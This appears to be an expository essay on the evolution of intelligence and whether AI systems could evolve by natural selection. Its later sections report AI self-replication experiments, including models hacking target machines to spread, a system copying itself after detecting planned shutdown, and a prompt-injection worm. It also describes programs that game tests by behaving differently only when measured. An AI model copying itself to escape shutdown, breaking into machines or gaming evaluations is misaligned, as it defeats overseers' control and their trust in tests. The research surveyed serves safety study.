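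Humans may also be the reason there is no second technological species. Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans have become the dominant tool-users and that every other human-like hominid species has disappeared. If the first species to reach human-level intelligence usually prevents others from following, its members will find themselves alone even if such intelligence evolves easily. But this cannot explain why no technological species evolved in the hundreds of millions of years before humans, when animals had brains and there was no such species to stop them.

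### The observation selection effect

Everyone who asks how likely human-level intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain circumstances contain observers. Every intelligent species will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, whether this happens on nine in ten planets with life or only one in a trillion. Our existence is therefore weak evidence about which figure is closer to the truth.

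Shulman and Bostrom apply this to an argument about artificial intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI to flight: birds and bats had shown that flight was possible before people achieved it, and animals show the same for intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers reasoned that if a mechanical process like evolution could produce human intelligence, people can probably produce it too, before long. Shulman and Bostrom reply that this also assumes that human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. Its evolution on Earth cannot establish that premise. In their extreme example, only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life produces human-level intelligence, and the inhabitants of that planet could still make Moravec's argument.

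Whether human-level intelligence was likely to evolve matters most to anyone hoping to create it by simulating evolution. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems in one year would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second, when the fastest supercomputer of the time could perform $10^{16}$. If evolution usually fails to produce human-level intelligence, engineers might also have to simulate many planets. Engineers can avoid much of evolution's waste and need not imitate evolution at all, so these figures don't show that AI is infeasible. Human brains prove that such intelligence is physically possible, but not that it is easy to find.

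How little our existence tells us about how likely intelligence was to evolve depends on an unsettled question about probability. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You are one of them, and you find that your room number is between 1 and 10.

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were chosen at random from all the people who exist. A low room number is certain after heads and has a probability of 1 in 100 after tails, so seeing one makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more people in them. That makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see the room number, and the two factors cancel, leaving even odds.

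Self-indication strongly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. In Shulman and Bostrom's extreme example, it multiplies the odds of that view by $10^{1000}$, enough to overwhelm almost any evidence from biology. It also implies that anyone who initially gave even a tiny probability to the universe containing infinitely many observers like us should conclude that it does. Shulman and Bostrom accept that some people will find such conclusions objectionable.

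Under self-sampling, if we count ourselves only among intelligent species, our existence is no evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve, so we have to rely more on biology. Intelligent observers will always find that their own ancestors evolved large brains, but they could have evolved on a planet without octopuses or other clever animals. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think that the convergent evolution of intelligence outside the human line is still evidence despite the selection effect, and that it counts against any extreme difficulty in getting from the first nervous systems to the brains of crows and elephants.

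Luck could still have mattered before or after that stretch. The worm-like ancestor may have passed on an unusually good kind of neuron to all its descendants. Or the last stage, from an ape's mind to a human one, may have been very improbable. A crow's intelligence may also work in a way that could never scale up to ours, much as a chess program can beat a grandmaster without being a step towards general intelligence.

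### Counting hard steps

The dates of past events can also provide evidence, because we can only observe a history in which intelligence evolved. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time intelligence took to evolve on Earth was within a small factor of the time the planet stays habitable. He saw no reason for the two periods to be similar, since one depends on mutation and natural selection and the other on the ageing of the Sun. Carter argued that if intelligence typically evolved much faster, we should have appeared when the Earth was young. If it typically takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, it never evolves on nearly all planets, and on the few where it does, it evolves within the time available, often late.

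In Carter's model, intelligence requires a series of hard steps, each of which would take longer on average than the whole habitable period. Let $T$ be the length of that period and suppose there are $n$ hard steps, which must happen in order. Once step $i$ is possible, it has a small constant chance $\lambda_i$ of happening per unit of time. When every $\lambda_i T$ is much smaller than 1, the probability of completing all the steps by time $t$ is approximately

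$$P(t)\approx\lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_n\,\frac{t^n}{n!}$$

Most planets never finish. Among those that finish within $T$, the share that had finished by an earlier time $t$ is $P(t)/P(T)=(t/T)^n$. Their average finishing time is $nT/(n+1)$, which leaves an average of $T/(n+1)$ remaining.

The other gaps have the same average length, because the $\lambda$s cancel in the ratio and leave every possible set of dates equally likely. The dates are distributed like $n$ darts thrown at random at a timeline and numbered from left to right. The darts cut the line into $n+1$ pieces, each with the same expected length.

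The spacing of the steps therefore doesn't show how hard they were. Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, illustrates this with someone who has one hour to pick five locks, which would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In one successful attempt, the three slowest picks took 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. Nobody could tell from those times which lock was the 100-hour one. Hanson concluded that life's early appearance on Earth doesn't show that life starts easily.

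If the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and 1 billion are left, then $5.5/(n+1)=1$ and $n=4.5$, which suggests four or five hard steps. Watson's (2008) best guess was also four, and Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) raised his earlier count of one or two. But a single remaining gap is very little data, so it is hard to exclude even one hard step or twelve. With one, 18% of planets where intelligence evolves would have a billion years or less left, and with twelve, 9% would have at least a billion.

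Recent climate models also give longer estimates of the time left. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (Zhu, Graham and Abbot, 2025) cites a revised estimate of 1.6 to 1.86 billion years for life on land and finds that more than 1 billion years is still likely under less favourable assumptions. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) estimates that photosynthetic life could last another 1.8 billion years. With 1.8 billion years left, the window in the same calculation is 6.3 billion years, which gives $n=2.5$, or two or three steps.

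A lower count of steps does not make intelligence much more likely, because each step can be arbitrarily improbable. If there are five steps and each takes 100 billion years on average, the chance of completing them all in 5.5 billion years is about 4 in a billion. If each takes a trillion years, the chance falls to about 4 in 100 trillion. Planets where all five steps happened would look the same in both cases.

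The model is more useful for identifying when hard steps are unlikely to have occurred. If there were five and the last has just happened, the chance that any of the other four fell within the preceding 6 million years is about 0.5%. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. The evolution of humans from earlier apes therefore probably did not require several very unlikely events, although it may have required one.

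### How rare is intelligent life?

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, estimated how hard the steps were instead of counting them. They chose four steps: the origin of life, complex (eukaryotic) cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They assumed the average time for each step could be anywhere from about five minutes (faster than bacteria divide) to $10^{19}$ years, with every order of magnitude equally likely. They then updated these estimates using dates from the fossil record, correcting for the fact that observers exist only on planets where every step happened.

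Before the update, there was an 18% probability that the steps were easy enough to give a planet like Earth more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence. The update lowered it to 0.03%. In a simpler version with only two steps, life and intelligence, the probability fell from 42% to 2.6%.

The result arises because the fossil record can rule out short typical times for a step but barely constrains long ones. If a step typically took a million years, it would have happened sooner than it did. But a step that typically takes a trillion years fits the record about as well as one that takes a quintillion, because observers would find the step completed in either case.

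Before looking at the fossils, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose an upper limit on how long a step could take on average. They then calculated what limit would give a more hopeful answer. In a three-step model, they would have to assume that no step takes more than about 40 billion years on average to get even a 10% probability that the rates produce intelligence more than a tenth of the time. They consider that limit unreasonable because so little is known about these steps. The conclusion also reverses under the self-indication assumption. Finding a second, independent origin of life would be strong evidence that the origin of life is not extremely rare, just as the more than 40 separate origins of multicellular life show that multicellularity was not a hard step.

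### Was the Earth ready any earlier?

Carter assumed that if intelligence were easy to evolve, nothing else would have delayed it. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Mills, Macalady and colleagues dispute this. They propose that there may be no hard steps, and that intelligence appeared late because the Earth was unsuitable for intelligent life for most of its history.

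A step is usually called hard because it happened only once, but Mills and colleagues give other explanations for that. One is that extinction can erase repeat cases. Biologists long thought that the ancestors of plants and algae were the only complex cells to turn captured bacteria into a permanent organ for photosynthesis. Then they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Its photosynthetic lineage has only three known species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If this lineage had died out long ago, nobody would know that the step had happened twice.

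The first success can also prevent a second by using up the available resources or changing the environment. Life may have prevented a second origin of life when photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life began. Mills and colleagues think humans may also have driven out other human species, perhaps including the Neanderthals, that could have reached a similar level of intelligence.

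They explain the timing mainly by oxygen. The air had almost none until about 2.2 to 2.4 billion years ago, roughly halfway through the Earth's history. Complex cells and animals need some. People need at least 53–59% of today's level to live somewhere permanently, judging by the highest settlements, and an open fire needs about 88%. Oxygen stabilised near its present level only 400 to 420 million years ago, so a species like ours could have lived here reliably for only the last 9% or so of the planet's history. Measured from that point, humans did not arrive especially late.

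Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version of their model in which the last two steps could not happen until the environment allowed them. This made faster steps more probable, but over 60% of the probability still fell on rates that would produce intelligence on fewer than one planet in a trillion. But the calculation kept the very broad starting assumptions, so it mainly confirms that dates alone cannot rule out extremely slow steps, and it gives no positive reason to think the steps were slow.

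Hard-steps theorists can cite the even spacing of the main candidates, but it is weaker support than it looks. Mills and colleagues list the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. But points placed at random on a timeline usually land quite unevenly. With five points, the standard deviation of a gap is about 85% of its average length. Some theorists have also used even spacing as a criterion for choosing the steps.

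The oxygen explanation leaves a coincidence unexplained. Even if geology set the schedule, it is unclear why oxygen took billions of years to build up in the air, which is similar to how long the planet stays habitable, rather than a tenth or ten times as long. Mills and colleagues suggest that the rise of oxygen may have been only a matter of time once photosynthesis existed, but they acknowledge that nobody knows whether the Earth's pace was typical, and that the rise could itself have been an unlikely event. They offer their account as a testable alternative to Carter's and do not claim to have refuted him.

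Telescopes may be able to test whether the early steps were easy. If they were, oxygen-rich air should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Finding this would still leave open how often animals on such planets become as intelligent as humans, which only signs of technology elsewhere could show directly.

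## Do today's AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection?

Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by selection are variation, heredity and differences in reproduction. They are easy to meet because the members of a population don't have to be alive or copy themselves. By this standard, AI systems in late 2026 already evolve by selection, although people do nearly all of the copying. Researchers have shown that some AI systems can copy themselves, but nobody has yet shown such copies evolving.

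### Variation

AI systems vary widely. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analyses 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many are fine-tuned versions of an earlier model, made by training its weights further, usually on a narrower task. Agents that run on the same model also differ, because people give them different instructions and tools and some keep notes between sessions.

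A company may run thousands of copies of a model at once, but the copies have identical weights, so selection among them could only act on differences in their instructions, tools and memories.

### Heredity

Computers can copy a model's weights exactly, which no organism can do with its genes. Exact copying produces no variation, but fine-tuning does, starting from the parent model's weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) represents repeated fine-tuning as a family tree. The root is a model that was not itself made by fine-tuning, and every other model has exactly one parent.

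Some models have more than one parent, because developers also merge the weights of several models into one. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* traces how traits pass between related models and change along the way. It takes the traits from metadata and from model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models. The results are therefore better evidence of how developers adapt and describe models than of whether behaviour is heritable.

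A developer can also train a new model on the outputs of an old one, which passes on some of the old model's behaviour without any of its weights, even if rival companies built the two models. Prompts and code spread more easily, since anyone can paste instructions written for one agent into another. A useful prompt can therefore spread without making the model it was written for any more common. Genes can spread between bacterial species in a similar way.

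Some agents change their own heritable material as they work. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) cites Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its prompt, skills and memory during a single run. A copy of the agent made afterwards would start with all these revisions, whereas animals can pass on what they learn only by teaching or example.

### Differences in reproduction

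Developers build on some models far more than others and abandon many altogether. It is less clear what counts as reproduction. When demand rises, a company starts more instances of its model, but these are not much like offspring. An instance stops when its work is done, and however well it performs, it leaves no descendants unless someone saves its notes or trains another model on its outputs.

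Running instances of a model are more like an animal's body cells, which Godfrey-Smith contrasts with the germ line. The stored weights play the role of the germ line, because developers make the next version from them.

Whether success depends on a system's own traits, and whether descendants inherit them, varies with the unit of selection.

| Unit | What determines how often people copy it | What its descendants inherit |
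|---|---|---|
| Model | Ability and running cost, but also licence terms and its maker's market position | Weights if developers fine-tune it; only behaviour if they train a new model on its outputs |
| Prompt | How well it works with the models in use at the time | Its wording, apart from edits |
| Agent configuration | How useful it is, which depends partly on the model that runs it | Instructions, tools and saved notes |
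| Product line | Sales, which depend on price, marketing and existing customers as well as quality | Staff, data, methods and brand |

AI models fit the theory of natural selection fairly well. Their abilities affect how widely people use them, and fine-tuned versions keep many of those abilities. But a mediocre model that comes installed on every phone may have more users than a better one. Its success would then depend on where its maker put it rather than on its abilities, much as an organism may survive because lightning struck its neighbour. If developers copied the model's quirks because it was popular, those quirks would spread even though they hadn't helped it succeed.

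Prompts reproduce fastest, but a prompt that works well with one model may be useless with the next, so its fitness can change whenever a company updates a model. Some prompts can also spread without people choosing to copy them. In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated a malicious prompt that passed from one AI application to another.

*Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that agents such as OpenClaw could spread much more easily than models. A few small text files, called the agent's configuration, turn a general model into a particular agent, so the agent can copy itself without obtaining any weights. But the copy needs outside resources, including a model to run on. If the model's provider cuts off access, the copy has to find another model or stop.

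One commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* objects to the name because these agents consist of code, memory and prompts, whereas a personality usually depends on the weights as well. The commenter thinks a personality can replicate fairly faithfully by a different route. The same files could produce quite different behavior on another model, so how much of an agent's character its copies inherit would depend on the model they run on.

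Product lines are the weakest candidates. They are few, they change slowly, and a successful one usually grows instead of leaving several separate descendants. Chance therefore has a large effect on which ones survive. A company and its AI systems might also succeed or fail together. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* considers whether humans and AI could form a new, higher-level unit of selection. Forming such a unit requires more than a change in how people store and pass on information.

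AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions with people's help, but so do bicycles, since manufacturers copy popular designs with changes and drop the others. Unlike bicycles, some AI systems can now set up working copies of themselves.

### How far AI systems can copy themselves

An AI system self-replicates when it makes a working copy of itself without a human carrying out the steps. Early tests measured the necessary skills separately. In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, which tests four kinds of skill: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, setting the model up on other computers, and keeping it running there. They tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time, although the models succeeded at many of the individual tasks.

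Scores on such tasks then rose quickly, from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute cautioned that models that succeed in simplified tests may not succeed in real conditions. A system that has to complete every step can also fail often even if it is good at each one. With a 90% chance of completing each of ten steps, it would finish only about 35% of the time.

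In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested whether AI systems could complete the whole process of self-replication. An attempt succeeded only if the copy worked like the original and kept running without it. Of 32 systems, 11 succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Larger models succeeded more often, with rates rising from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. But the researchers told the systems to replicate and gave them access to the computer that would hold the copy.

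The tests mainly used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A system that runs on a company's private model can copy its own files, but the copy still depends on the company's servers and stops working when the company shuts the model down.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the systems had to break into the other computer themselves. One open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, produced a working copy in 19% of the attempts it did not refuse. When its copies tried to make further copies, the rate fell to 9% at the second stage and 6% at the third. Each stage used different targets, so the falling rates do not show that the copies were less capable.

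In a separate test, researchers gave a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, one prompt on a machine in Canada. Without further human help, it and its copies spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India within 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the experiment.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, setting up a working copy in 81% of the attempts it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, managed 6%. Neither model had access to its own weights, so Air and colleagues had them install Qwen instead. Like the enzyme in Spiegelman's test tube, Claude was copying something other than itself, so the copies inherited none of its skill at making them.

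The targets were also easy. Each had one simple weakness and lacked the defences a company would normally use, and the researchers told the agents which machine to attack.

In work for Anthropic published on 12 October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied self-replication on cheap household devices. They report that models with up to 30 billion parameters can do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. The larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate.

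Hardware may be less of a barrier than it seems. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware that Zhou and Freeman tried. Their team also ran a fairly large model, slowly, across 15 inexpensive Android TV boxes, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. But according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), the tests left out some security measures and did not show replication through commercial data centres.

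All these experiments measure whether a system can replicate, not whether it will try. Air and colleagues note that the AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests. Other researchers have set up situations that provoked attempts. Pan and colleagues observed cases in which a system working on an unrelated task found signs that people intended to shut it down and copied itself without being told to. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when under pressure in their work and given the means.

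### What sustained evolution would still need

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, warn that evolving AI could become a grave threat, but they agree that self-replication so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution". They think self-replication could allow AI to move from a breeder setting to an ecosystem setting. For that to happen, self-copying systems would have to find their own computing power, last for many generations, and differ in heritable ways that affect copying.

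Few servers on the public internet have chips suitable for running the models that Air and colleagues tested, and the researchers expect that finding vulnerable ones would be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Household devices are far more common but much slower, and Zhou and Freeman expect a population of replicators on them to take days to double.

For the line to survive, each agent must also leave at least one working copy on average. At the 6% success rate in the third stage of the experiment, this would take about 16 attempts per agent, not counting refusals. That may be possible with enough time and targets, just as an oak can reproduce even though most of its acorns fail. But the targets' owners would be trying to remove the agent. Air and colleagues cite an estimate by the security company Mandiant that organisations typically take ten days to detect an intrusion. In that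 time, agents could go through 240 generations if they copied themselves once an hour, but only three if each copy took three days.

A variant with a 10% advantage needs about 145 generations to grow from one in a million to half the population. That would take four and a half days at 45 minutes per generation, or about 14 months at three days per generation. The population could not keep doubling for that long, because after 33 doublings a single agent would have more descendants than there are people. For most of those generations, the population would have to stay limited in size, with new copies replacing old ones. The longest chain in the experiment by Air and colleagues had three generations of copies.

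The copies in these experiments also lacked variation that selection could act on. In the chain that crossed three continents, each agent passed on the same weights and the original prompt. Copies in other runs differed slightly in how the agents had set them up, but there is no evidence that these differences affected further copying. If no heritable trait varies, the covariance in the Price equation is zero, however fast the population grows.

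Heritable differences between the models affected copying. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the requests in the first stage, while the smaller Qwen3.6-35B refused none. When it tried, the larger model succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 13% for the smaller one. But if refusals count as failures, the larger model's success rate falls to 7%. If the two models competed under these conditions, the smaller one would spread faster despite being less skilled, because it never refused. However, this comparison rests on only nine successes for one model and four for the other, and the researchers ran the models separately.

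For selection to continue, variation would also have to arise within the population. Changing the weights requires further training, which is harder than running a model. Even then, a copy might not inherit the change. In some of the experiments, agents downloaded the public version of the model instead of copying the weights on their own machine, so any changes they had made to their weights would have been lost.

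Prompts and notes are easier to change than weights, so agent configurations would probably start to evolve first. *Personality Self-Replicators* warns that evolution could quickly make such agents more troublesome once they began to spread, though it does not consider them a likely threat to human existence. Rewriting can also destroy adaptations. If agents reworded their instructions each time they were copied and tended to return to standard phrasing, the copying bias in the Price equation could cancel the effect of selection.

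### Acting together is not evolving

Large numbers of agents could also cause harm together without evolving. For example, a developer might start a thousand agents to test their hacking ability, and many of them might exchange messages, agree on a target outside the test and break into it.

This would be a serious failure of control, but not natural selection. For selection to occur, agents that joined the attack would have to leave more copies than agents that did not, and those copies would have to inherit the tendency to join. In this example, the developer started every agent, and none left copies.

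The messages would be a better candidate for a unit of selection. If agents repeated some messages more than others because of their content, and changed the wording in the process, the messages could evolve even though the agents did not.

### Why computer worms have not evolved

Self-copying software has spread across the internet since at least 1988, when a worm written by Robert Morris, a graduate student, reached thousands of computers. Many other worms have followed. They reproduce quickly on machines that their creators do not own, and an industry tries to destroy them. Worms have become more capable almost entirely because people have written better ones, even though these conditions seem ideal for natural selection.

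Computer worms have very little useful variation. Computers copy files so accurately that a worm's millionth copy is normally identical to its first. A copying error is much more likely to break the program than to improve it. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, the fitness landscape is extremely rugged.

Some malicious programs alter their code with every copy to escape antivirus software. This usually changes the code's appearance but not what the program does. If each copy generates a new disguise at random, the next generation does not inherit a disguise that happens to work well.

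Worms also tend to rely on particular security flaws. Once computer owners fix a flaw, a worm that cannot exploit another dies out, and later worms inherit nothing from it unless a programmer reuses its code. Programmers do learn from successful worms, so improvements accumulate, but people choose which ones to keep, as breeders do.

A language model could supply the variation that computer worms lack, because it can change a program or a prompt in ways that usually still work. Zhou and Freeman point out that it could also deal with unfamiliar devices. An agent's solution to a new problem would contribute to evolution only if the agent passed it on, perhaps in its notes, and it helped the agent's descendants make more copies.

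The history of computer worms is therefore good evidence that self-copying alone does not lead to open-ended evolution, but weak evidence about programs that can sensibly rewrite themselves. Their history is more reassuring about defence, since security companies have contained worms for decades, though without eliminating them. Agents that could look for a new flaw after someone fixed the old one would be harder to contain.

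### Measuring whether a system could evolve

Rana and Singh want regulators to check for the conditions of evolution directly. They propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing checks on AI, which mostly concern what a model can do and how people intend to use it. The assessment would cover the model together with the tools and memory around it, and would look for five properties:

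- the ability to copy itself or start new instances without human help
- prompts, memories, tools, code or other features that persist from one version to the next
- ways of producing variants, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging
- selection pressures, including rewards, benchmarks, user engagement and sales
- access to outside resources, such as web browsers, cloud computing or robots

They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, tools and model merges. Investigators could use these records to trace a harmful trait to its source and find the other systems that had inherited it. Agents could be released only under fixed rules. For example, an agent could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and developers would need to be able to revoke each variant and test that it accepts shutdown.

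The proposal calls for measurable thresholds but gives no numbers. Many ordinary agents would already have most of the five properties. For example, an office assistant that saves notes, revises its own instructions, uses a browser and competes for customers lacks only the ability to copy itself. The assessment would therefore depend heavily on self-replication. A yes-or-no test would be of little use because it would not distinguish a system that succeeds once in a hundred attempts on an undefended machine from one that can maintain a growing population. Regulators would need to know how many working copies each agent leaves in realistic conditions, and how reliably those copies inherit changes that affect further copying.

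Two leading developers have given self-replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that OpenAI moved self-replication from its tracked capabilities to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model can be released. Anthropic's rules originally required stronger safeguards for models capable of autonomous replication, but the 2026 version dropped this capability from the thresholds for those safeguards.

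## What happens when software is allowed to evolve?

Computer worms copy themselves but hardly evolve, because almost any random change to an ordinary program breaks it. Since about 1990, researchers have built small artificial worlds in which altered programs often keep working. These programs meet Lewontin's conditions, so they really do evolve. Researchers can also rerun these worlds with one thing changed, which nobody can do with the history of life.

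### Parasites in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray described one of the first such worlds, Tierra, in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Tierra was a simulated computer whose memory usually held 60,000 instructions. Ray put in a single program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. He set no goal for its descendants, which competed for memory and processor time. Occasional errors in the simulated processor produced mutants.

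Ray designed Tierra's programming language to tolerate mutation. In most machine code, an instruction to jump to another part of the program gives an exact address, so a small error can send the program somewhere meaningless. A jump in Tierra instead gives a short pattern, and the computer searches in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern and continues from there. Ray took the idea from protein molecules, which find each other by matching shapes.

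This way of jumping also let programs use one another's code. Only the program that owned a block of memory could write to it, but other programs could run the instructions there. Some mutants lost their copying code but still reproduced, because their jumps ran a neighbour's copying code instead. These parasites were shorter than their hosts and so took less time to copy, but they could reproduce only with a host nearby. Hosts immune to parasites also evolved, as did programs that exploited the parasites. Ray told the University of Delaware's magazine, Messenger, that he had not expected such variety.

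The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the original, according to the magazine. Its shorter length alone would have made it about 3.6 times as fast, so its code must also have become more efficient. Tierra gave programs processor time whether or not they did anything useful with it, so they had little to gain from solving any problems except those they caused each other.

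### Rewarding programs for solving problems

Avida, a later system, does reward problem-solving. A program that performs logic operations on the numbers it receives gets more processor time, so it copies itself faster. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how complex abilities evolve. The hardest operation compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they match. Two bits match if both are 1 or both are 0, so a program that can already detect each case only has to combine the results.

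When selection also favoured simpler operations, programs often evolved complex ones by building on the simpler ones that had evolved earlier. The first programs to perform a complex operation differed from their parents by only one or two mutations. They inherited the rest of their code from ancestors that had succeeded for other reasons. No particular intermediate step was essential, so programs could evolve the same ability by different routes.

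This fits Godfrey-Smith's view that selection helps create new traits. The researchers chose which simpler operations to reward, though, so their experiment shows that complex abilities can evolve when the intermediate steps are rewarded, but not how often such steps are rewarded outside the laboratory.

### Organisms that were slow only when tested

A reward or a test can also select for something its designer didn't intend. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. In one, a program got a perfect score by deleting the files that contained the correct answers.

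Charles Ofria, one of the researchers in the Avida study, wanted to know how digital organisms evolve to withstand frequent mutations, and he didn't want them to become faster at copying themselves in the meantime. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Replication rates stayed level at first but later began to rise.

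Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some mutants stopped replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main population. He changed the test to use the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose because some organisms now randomized whether they performed the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing.

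A mutant took the test only once, when the mutation occurred, so the gamble was worthwhile. If the test halves a variant's chance of survival but its descendants then have a 10% advantage in every generation, they make up the loss in a little over seven generations. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and deleting any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

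Mutants differed in how they responded to inputs, and the test removed those that were fast while it was measuring them. It therefore favoured organisms that were slow only during the test, even though they had no awareness of being tested. Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions, partly because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often tests fail this way.

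### Copying that nobody programmed

Ray and the Avida researchers started with programs written to copy themselves, but in *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started with random ones. Their main experiments use a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each 64 bytes long, which run in an extension of Brainfuck, a very simple programming language. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. The computer picks two programs at random, joins them end to end, runs the result as a single program and splits it in two again. Programs can overwrite themselves and each other while they run, and nothing scores them.

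By chance, a program may contain a loop that copies the program's own bytes over the program placed after it, replacing that program with a second copy. Both copies can then do the same to other programs, and their numbers grow until few other programs are left. Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. Before such a program appears, selection has little to act on, because programs have no offspring that reliably resemble them.

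The programming language affects whether self-copying programs arise. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw them arise in several languages, including the instruction sets of two real microprocessors, but not in one called SUBLEQ. Self-copying programs can be written in SUBLEQ, but the shortest that people have written are much longer than those that arose in the other languages.

At first, interactions between programs seemed an effective way to produce self-copiers. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a team that includes two of the original researchers, tested this in *BFF* by checking whether individual programs could copy themselves, instead of waiting for one to take over. The original system went through about 5 million programs on average before the first self-copier appeared. Generating programs at random took about 29 million, but only about 450,000 when each byte had an even chance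 of being an instruction. A self-copier still needs interactions to spread, because it spreads by overwriting other programs.

These programs copy less than a living cell does. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) points out that they copy their own descriptions but not the means of producing a new organism, which their world supplies as part of its "laws of physics". Spiegelman's RNA also did not copy the machinery that reproduced it.

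Neural networks can also copy their own descriptions, if people train them to. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, Shvartzman and Ram (2024) evolved a population of 1,000 networks for 6,000 generations. Each network learned to recognise handwritten digits and to copy a string of 100 bits that encoded its own design. Networks that recognised digits better had more offspring, and copying mistakes acted as mutations. The string also determined how much of its training a network devoted to copying, so the mutation rate could evolve. Unlike a fine-tuned language model, offspring inherited only the design, not the weights, so they had to learn both tasks from scratch.

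### When copying and problem-solving evolve together

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) combined random starting programs with rewards for solving problems. The experiment divided 524,288 programs, each 32 bytes of machine code for the Z80 microprocessor, among 32 grids. Each grid had its own formula to calculate, such as $x^2+1$. Programs that gave the right answer for three sample inputs were more likely to interact with another program. These interactions gave a program more opportunities to reproduce, but it could do so only if it contained code that copied it over its partner.

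The first successful self-copiers needed all 32 bytes for copying, which left no room for calculation. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Later, a type that used the Z80's instruction for copying a whole block of memory took over. This instruction needed only a few bytes, so programs could copy themselves and also solve tasks. Rewarding problem-solving sped up the compact type's spread, but it took over even when the researchers removed the rewards, because it also withstood mutation better.

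Cicala and colleagues also penalised long calculations. The chance that a program would interact after solving its task was

$$p = 1 - C\,\frac{k}{512}$$

where $k$ is the average number of steps it took in the test, 512 is the maximum, and $C$ sets the size of the penalty. With $C=0.3$, a program that took 100 steps had about a 94% chance of interacting, while one that used all 512 had a 70% chance. Programs that failed the test had a 30% chance however many steps they took.

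Programs evolved to halt once they had calculated the answer. Halting ended only the current execution, and the program stayed in its grid and could still reproduce. But halting could be a disadvantage when programs met a partner, because a program that halts too early doesn't copy itself. In a minority of runs of the experiment, programs evolved that halted early only during the test. One of the processor's registers (small storage locations) held the test input, a number from 0 to 15, but always held zero when programs interacted. These programs halted if the number was not zero. As in Ofria's experiment, an accidental difference between the test and the rest of the world was enough for programs to evolve different behaviour in the test.

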